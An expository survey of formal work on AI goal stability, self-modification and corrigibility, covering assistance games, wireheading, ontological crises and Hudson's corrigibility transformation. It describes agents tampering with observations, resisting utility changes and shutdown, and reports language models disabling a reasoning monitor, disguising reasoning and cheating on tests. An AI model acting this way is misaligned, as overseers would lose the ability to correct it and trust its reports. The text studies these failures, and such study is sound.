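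In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes a new model of AI in which the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of evidence about them is human behaviour. The formal version is an assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes as a game where a user and an assistant share a reward function that the assistant doesn't know at first.

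Cohen replies in his essay that changing the kind of evidence doesn't remove the problem if the agent also has to learn how its world works. The librarian robot sees its owner's choices through a camera. One hypothesis is that its goal depends on what the owner wants, and another is that it depends on what the camera records the owner choosing. The second hypothesis gives the robot a reason to control the recording.

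The assistance game excludes the second hypothesis by assumption, because its rules specify which events are the human's actions and whose preferences count. If designers could build that assumption into a physical agent, Russell's objection would succeed. To do that, they would have to define a human action so precisely that no forged recording, bribe or threat qualified, even though the agent would understand the world better than they do. Cohen's reply is strongest against an agent that learns this definition from data.

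Assistance games can themselves also give the assistant an incentive to interfere with observations. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that this can happen when the human chooses better options more often than worse ones but sometimes makes mistakes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In its model, the assistant observes the human's actions directly, so there is no camera to corrupt.

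### Utility for whole histories

AIXI's designers could also remove the reward channel and give the agent a utility function instead. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work out the mathematics for a function $u$ that scores entire histories of actions and percepts. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu,u}=\int u\,dP_{\nu^\pi}$$

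The integral averages $u$ over all the histories that could result from following π, given the agent's beliefs ν. A best policy is certain to exist if $u$ is continuous, which means that events far enough in the future barely affect its value. Otherwise, there may be no best policy. For example, an agent might be able to collect a single prize worth $1-1/t$ at a time $t$ of its choice. The prize is worth 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, so waiting one more step is always better.

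An agent whose utility function is defined over histories can still use the delusion box to fake its observations, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does. Designers could give a low score to any history in which the agent tampers with its senses, but they would have to recognise every form of tampering from the record of actions and percepts alone.

They would also have to score histories that stop, since the universal mixture's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, and proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, death is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If rewards run from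 0 to 1, it tries to stay alive, but if we subtract 1 from each reward, so that they run from -1 to 0, no life can score higher than death.

Experience also misleads such an agent about its risks. Each time it survives, hypotheses that gave it a chance of dying lose weight, so its estimate of that chance on the path it actually follows falls to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still expect to die if it does something else.

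Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, since a program may stop just because it is a bad predictor. They therefore propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way the history could continue and assumes the worst one. This calculation is called a Choquet integral. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives no reward, so both interpretations give the same value.

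They disagree in an example where the smallest reward is 1. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives it. Rewards are multiplied by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on.

| Policy | Value if the missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
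| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

On the second interpretation, the agent prefers the dangerous action because it assumes it will keep collecting at least 1 per cycle after the interaction has ended. That would be a serious error for a robot that can be destroyed. The advantage of this interpretation is that if a program can approximate the agent's utility function and beliefs from below, it can also approximate the expected utility from below. On the death interpretation, this can fail if rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. The mixture of computable measures that Wyeth published in 2026 has no missing probability, but an agent using it would have to represent its own death in some other way.

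### Utility for states of the world

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes a utility function that scores the state of the world in the agent's own learned model. A tidying robot with this function would predict that reprogramming the delusion box changes its camera image but leaves the papers on the floor. It would gain nothing by doing so, because its utility depends on the papers. The approach requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

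A self-improving agent will also replace its model with better ones, and the new model may lack the things that its goal refers to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer assigns a value to anything. AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal refers only to percepts, whose format never changes. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a stand-in for the changes that people want in the world.

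His own solution is to translate the new model into the old one. Let $U$ be the utility function for states of the old model, and let φ (phi) turn each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old. The utility of a new state is then the average of $U$ over that distribution. A program finds φ by adjusting it together with a translation in the other direction until each model, used through the translations, predicts nearly the same movements and observations as the other.

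De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

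The translation preserves other goals less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same method would give a utility of 1 to the new second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one. The designers' reason for choosing the second cell determines whether the middle cell should count as half a success, and neither model contains that reason. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and presents it as a way to get others working on the problem.

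### A goal worth preserving

Maximizing the reward signal is the easiest goal to preserve as the agent rewrites itself, because the goal keeps its meaning however the agent's world model changes. It is also a poor goal to preserve, since every improvement in planning makes the agent better at gaining access to the reward channel and defending it. A self-improving AIXI would instead need a utility function that scores the world as the agent models it, including futures in which the agent no longer exists. The agent would treat rewards and corrections as evidence about what that function should be.

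The goal has to include, from the beginning, a rule for translating the utility function into each new world model. Otherwise, a successor could keep every symbol of the function and apply it to the wrong things. Russell's approach helps somewhat with cases like the second cell, because an agent that is unsure what its designers meant has a reason to ask them. But "the designers" and "asking" are also terms in its world model, so the agent has to translate them correctly too. Nobody has yet specified a goal for such an agent that meets all these requirements.

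## When a self-modifying agent keeps its goal

Even a well-specified goal would be useless if the agent later replaced it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to keep their goals from changing. He calls this tendency a drive, meaning that a system will have it unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

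Omohundro's standard example is a robot that values only winning games of chess. Suppose it expects to win 800 of its next 1,000 games, and someone proposes changing its utility function so that it values checkers equally. After the change, it would divide its time between the two games and win about 400 of each. The new function would give that future a score of 800, but the robot has to decide using its current function, which gives it 400. It would therefore resist the change, as he argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013).

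In a lecture transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro adds that an agent would try to state its goal explicitly. If its designers left the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, a bad rewrite could turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them. He also doubts that designers could just forbid self-modification, since an agent that can't edit its own code could build another agent to do the work or run new software on top of the old.

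Omohundro allows for exceptions. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent with enemies might adopt a function that values revenge and show it to them to deter them. An agent may also give in to a threat. If the chess robot's owner will switch it off unless it accepts a new function, winning 400 games is better than winning none. In all these cases, the stored function has effects beyond the actions it leads the agent to choose.

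*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) models agents that resemble AIXI but can rewrite their own code. The environment can read that code but cannot change it. In the paper's Simpleton Gambit, the environment gives an agent what it values if the agent turns itself into a simple-minded program. Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 per cycle to any agent whose program always outputs the same action, and at most 0.5 to any other. An agent that maximises reward should then turn itself into such a program. The change is a success by the agent's original utility function, although the new program would be unable to respond if the reward stopped.

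### Three ways to value a change

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent foresees how it will behave after a change and judges the result by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues show what happens when either assumption fails. In their model of self-modification, where an action can also replace the agent's policy or utility function, they define three ways to calculate the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$:

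$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & Q(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{new}}(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & Q(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{old}}(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & Q(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{old}}(hae)+\gamma V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(hae)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $e$ is the next percept, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V$ is the expected total utility from then on if the policy in the superscript makes the choices. The agent has the utility function $u_{\text{old}}$ and the policy $\pi$ when it decides, and its action installs $u_{\text{new}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$. The ignorant and realistic agents use $u_{\text{old}}$ to judge the entire future. The hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.

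Consider again the chess-playing agent that can use a bug to set its own utility to 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a utility of 1 in every cycle adds up to 10, and suppose good play earns an average of 0.6 per cycle, or 6 in total. After the change, the agent has no reason to choose good moves, so suppose its moves would earn an average of only 0.1 by the original function.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of setting it to 1 | Choice |
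|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because no policy can have a value above 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that it does so in every environment. They warn that the agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop, but that it might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

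The ignorant agent calculates values as if its present policy will make all later choices, even if it installs a different one. A second theorem shows that such an agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may make a disastrous one by accident. AIXI is ignorant in this sense because in its formula the same maximiser chooses every later action. An agent may have an accurate model of how rewriting its code would change its behaviour and still be ignorant, if it doesn't use that model to calculate values.

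The realistic agent gets 0.6 from its present move and then expects 0.1 per cycle, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. It therefore does not change its utility function. It might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened, because that would change the function's input and not the function itself.

### Why a realistic agent's changes are harmless

The third theorem says that if the first policy $\pi_1$ maximises realistic value, then every later policy $\pi_t$ acts just as well by the first utility function:

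$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h))=Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h))$$

This holds for every history $h$ that the agent's own actions can lead to. The proof is by induction:

1. The first policy acts optimally by assumption.
2. Suppose that the policy at time $t$ also acts optimally, and that its action installs $\pi_{t+1}$.
3. Suppose that $\pi_{t+1}$ would do worse than $\pi_1$ after some percept. It can't make up for this by doing better after another percept, because $\pi_1$ is already optimal.
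4. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so installing $\pi_{t+1}$ has a lower expected value than taking the same action in the world and installing $\pi_1$.
5. The action at time $t$ was therefore not optimal, which contradicts step 2. So $\pi_{t+1}$ must act optimally after every percept, and the argument repeats for the next policy.

Suppose a new policy has a flaw that lowers utility by 5 units, but only after a percept with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With $\gamma=0.9$, the flaw reduces the value of installing the policy by 0.9 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.0045. A perfect maximiser rejects the policy even for a difference this small.

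The agent may still make changes that leave its performance the same, such as installing a differently written program that takes the same actions. Its utility function doesn't have to penalize self-modification, which helps because it would be hard to write a penalty that stopped every harmful change and allowed the useful ones. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of ignorant agents.

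Later policies may act badly in situations that the agent should never reach. But in a physical machine, a hardware fault could cause an action that the agent didn't choose and put the agent in one of those situations.

### What the theorem assumes

Step 4 requires the agent to notice every difference in expected value, however small. The agent must also know how each policy it could install would behave. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this requirement an important next step. Relaxing it for a successor that reasons better than the agent leads back to the Löbian obstacle.

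The proof also assumes that beliefs and utilities are "modification-independent", meaning that what the agent observes and how it scores the result depend on its actions in the world but not on its code. The Simpleton Gambit violates this assumption because the rewards depend on the agent's code. So does a threat of revenge that works because others can inspect the agent's code. A faster program can also violate it, since a physical agent that finishes its calculations sooner may receive different percepts.

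This is a serious restriction because speed is one of the main reasons to improve a program. The theorem shows that the ability to self-modify is safe for an agent that already acts optimally and so doesn't need it. An agent that needs to improve must be making mistakes, and it may also make mistakes about which changes to accept.

### An agent that is almost perfect

An agent with nearly perfect judgement need not keep its goal nearly intact, as Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) proved in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They consider an ε-optimiser, an agent whose choice has an expected total utility within ε of the best possible. If utility in each step lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the total can be at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this maximum is 100, so an agent with ε = 0.01 initially falls short of the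 best possible total by at most a ten-thousandth of the maximum.

Let δ be the utility that the agent can expect to lose from step $t$ onwards because of its earlier modifications, as measured at step $t$. At step 1, the agent discounts this loss by $\gamma$ for each of the $t-1$ steps in between, so it counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. Because the agent is an ε-optimiser at step 1, we know that $\gamma^{t-1}\delta\le\varepsilon$. Dividing by $\gamma^{t-1}$, and adding that the agent can't lose more than everything, gives

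$$\delta\le\min\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

With ε = 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit doubles about every 69 steps:

| Steps since the start | Greatest expected loss from then on, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 700 | 11 |
| 800 | 31 |
| 917 | 100 |

An agent can come very close to this limit. Tětek and colleagues describe a chain of policies in which each one installs the next. The early policies take the right action, which earns 1, and the later ones take the wrong action, which earns 0. If the switch comes after step 917, the total loss discounted to step 1 is $0.99^{917}\times100$, or 0.0099, which is within the permitted error.

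These figures are averages over possible histories, and a rare history can go wrong much sooner. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent's first percept is a warning light, and the agent has installed a policy that earns nothing after seeing it. The policy would lose 99 units if the light came on, but this again reduces the expected total by only 0.0099.

Making the agent more accurate helps little. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 postpones the possible total loss by only 458 steps. Heavier discounting makes this loss possible sooner. With ε = 0.01 and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent could lose everything after about 66 steps.

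If the designers really care less about later utility, this is not a problem, because by their standard the loss is never more than ε. But if they introduced discounting only to make planning easier, they have built an agent that treats the ruin of its long-term performance as a negligible loss.

The deterioration depends on self-modification as well as discounting. If an agent can't modify itself and its decision procedure stays within ε of the best choice in every situation, it will still be within ε at step 918. A self-modifying agent may by then have replaced that procedure with one that has no such limit. To prevent this, an acceptance rule would have to require each new version to stay within ε of the best choice when it runs, without discounting its future mistakes from the present.

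### Errors of knowledge

Tětek and colleagues find that mistaken knowledge is different, because the error is passed on but doesn't grow. If an agent optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, then by the third theorem of Everitt and colleagues, all its successors will act just as well by that same function.

If the function is wrong by at most ε in each step, the agent's estimate of any policy's total is wrong by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. It may overestimate one policy by this much and underestimate the best policy by the same amount, so it can lose at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Tětek and colleagues derive similar limits for wrong beliefs and for discounting the future too heavily. The table compares them for agents that could earn at most 100:

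| What is wrong | Limit on the loss at the start | Limit after 917 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility is up to 0.01 below the best | 0.01 | 100 |
| Utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step | 2 | 2 |
| Predictions of the next percept are off by up to 0.01 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Discount factor is 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 | 87 |

A loss that doesn't grow may still be enormous. Small prediction errors add up over a long future, and the third agent could lose nearly everything from the beginning. The formula for wrong beliefs may overstate the worst case by up to a factor of two. The impatient agent would rather earn 1 in each of the next seven steps and nothing afterwards than wait seven steps and then earn 1 forever. It loses about 86 units by this choice, measured with the correct discount factor.

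If an agent has several kinds of error, the formula adds them together, and only the error from imperfect optimisation grows with time. This favours agents that optimise reliably even when their knowledge is imperfect. But the distinction is hard to maintain for a physical agent, because limited computing power affects both what it knows and how well it chooses.

The growing limit is a bound on the worst possible loss and doesn't estimate the likely loss. To reach it, an agent would have to concentrate its whole permitted error in one delayed catastrophe, and nothing in the model suggests that ordinary mistakes take that form. The model also lets the agent modify itself in any way at any time, and nobody ever corrects it. Tětek and colleagues chose the worst case because a formal guarantee has to cover it. They suspect that losses would grow similarly under a range of realistic assumptions,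 but leave this to future work, along with the question of whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself.

### Slowing goals down

Designers could give an agent the further goal of keeping its other goals stable, instead of assuming that it will protect them. Goertzel (2024) calls this a metagoal in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. He prefers this to making part of the system unchangeable because he expects an advanced system to find ways around fixed parts, for example by bribing or persuading the people who maintain them.

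Let $G(t)$ be the agent's goals at time $t$, and let $d$ measure how different two sets of goals are. Goertzel's first metagoal tells the agent to make each change smaller than the one before by a constant factor $c$ below 1:

$$d\big(G(t+N),\,G(t)\big)<c\cdot d\big(G(t),\,G(t-N)\big)$$

where $N$ is the length of each interval. If the first change has size 1 and $c$ is 0.9, the later changes are smaller than 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. All of them together, including the first, add up to less than $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The goals must therefore settle down, but they could settle almost ten times as far from the original as the first change took them.

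Goertzel then appeals to the contraction mapping theorem. Under this theorem, if a process always brings any two points closer together by at least a constant factor, repeating it leads from every starting point to the same final point. He argues that the metagoal makes an agent's development behave like this on average, so that it approaches a stable pattern.

The argument has a gap, because the metagoal compares an agent with its own past, not with other agents. One agent could settle into preserving books and another into burning them, each changing its goals in smaller and smaller steps, without the two sets of goals ever getting closer. If the theorem did apply to goals, all agents would end up with the same pattern of goals wherever they started, so the designers' choice of goals would unfortunately make no difference in the long run.

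Random disturbances can also move the agent's goals far from the original ones, because the metagoal refers only to its recent goals. Goertzel accepts that disturbances will keep the changes from shrinking to nothing, and he compares the agent to a damped oscillator that trembles slightly around its resting point. But an oscillator also has a spring that pulls it back to that point, while the metagoal provides only the damping. If random events move the goals by 0.01 units in each interval, the goals will typically be about 1 unit from where they started after 10,000 intervals, or 100 units if all the moves are in the same direction.

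Goertzel lists other ways the metagoal could fail. The agent may give it too little attention, a rare event may cause a large jump, or the measure $d$ may leave out something important. The agent may also find self-modifications that get around the metagoal. In the most flexible version, the agent can revise both the metagoal and the measure, using the old measure to judge how much the new one differs. If the old measure is too lenient, the agent could then adopt an even more lenient one.

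A second kind of metagoal lets goals keep changing, by at most a fixed amount per interval, and has the agent search for self-modifications that lead to a stable pattern. The argument for it relies on Schauder's theorem, which gives conditions under which a mapping leaves some point unchanged. Here, the system's possible states must stay within limits, any mixture of two possible states must also be possible, and small changes in the present must have small effects later. Finite hardware makes the first condition plausible. Goertzel defends the other two by treating a state as a probability distribution over behaviours, which may change smoothly even when individual decisions don't.

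The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will ever reach the stable point. When a disc keeps turning, for example, its centre stays still, but every other point circles the centre forever and never reaches it. Goertzel relies on the agent's search to find a stable pattern. He notes that the agent may have to simulate many variants of itself, which suits one with far more computing power than its ordinary work needs. He describes his mathematics as a sketch and hopes to bias a system towards stability, not to guarantee it.

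Designers could stop the slow drift by limiting how far the agent's goals may move from the original ones. But if the original goal was wrong, this limit would also keep the agent close to it.

### Resisting correction

These arguments apply equally to good and bad goals. The chess robot's calculation, 800 wins against 400, is the same whether the person who wants to add checkers is a vandal or the designer correcting a mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to change its first utility function. An agent that accepts such corrections is called corrigible.

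A realistic agent may also disable parts of its own learning. Suppose its designers program it to replace its utility function as it learns more about what they want. The current function will usually give a low score to a future in which the agent follows a different one, so the agent has a reason to switch off the learning. Russell's proposal avoids this because the goal, to realise people's preferences, stays the same while the agent learns what those preferences are. A realistic agent may also remove a routine that makes it explore at random, since random actions usually lower expected utility. It could then remain stuck with a false model of the world.

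The obvious ways to stop an agent from resisting shutdown create new incentives. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target. One tile on the direct path sometimes sends a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables that tile. By default, the agent takes the direct path and refuses any request. If the designers forbid refusals, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting, it goes back to the tile to trigger more requests.

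Hudson's solution is to let the agent refuse requests at no cost, and then reward it as if it had refused while adding a small bonus for accepting. If an agent can refuse for free, it has no reason to spend time or resources on preventing requests. Every action $a$ now has two versions, $a_0$ for refusing and $a_1$ for accepting, and the new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot[\,i=1\,]$$

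Here $s$ is the present state, and $Q_G(s,a_0)$ is the expected total reward under the original goal $G$ if the agent refuses requests and goes on pursuing $G$. The last term is the bonus δ, which it receives only for accepting. For example, suppose the direct path is worth 9 if nothing stops the agent, the detour is worth 8, and the tile sends a request half the time. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

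| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Direct path, accept | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Button first, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Button first, accept | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent now takes the direct path and accepts any request. It receives the whole reward as soon as it chooses and gives no weight to later rewards, so it loses nothing if a request then changes its goal. It still takes the future into account, because $Q_G$ includes the predicted consequences. Hudson proves that, until a request arrives, the agent pursues the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. The proof assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal, which is similar to the assumption of modification-independence.

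Hudson also proposes a version for agents that create other agents, which a self-improving agent does whenever it builds a successor. The designers heavily penalize any action that creates an agent that won't accept corrections. They would need a list of all such actions, which Hudson doesn't say how to produce. He suggests that, for now, the list could consist of training neural networks on goals that aren't corrigible.

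In one experiment, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating on the tests. The prompt said that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they did so only 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat in 92.2% of cases, as intended, because the method leaves a bad goal in place but keeps the model from preventing the goal's correction. The experiment tested only whether models follow a transformed goal described in a prompt. Agents that Hudson trained on transformed rewards also behaved mostly as intended, but only in small grid worlds.

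A corrigible agent can do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to stop. The transformation also covers only requests that arrive through channels the designers have approved. In one of the grid worlds, the intended behaviour includes disabling a tile that sends shutdown signals through any other channel. A physical agent might try to stop a bystander from unplugging it unless the designers had included unplugging as an approved channel. Defining the channels so that no forged request counts raises the same difficulty as defining a human action in an assistance game.

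Such an agent protects its goal from accidents and from its own rewrites, but not from whoever controls the update channel. Hudson warns that these people could redirect a beneficial agent to serve their private interests. He suggests that regulation or oversight bodies might decide who may send updates and what those updates may change.
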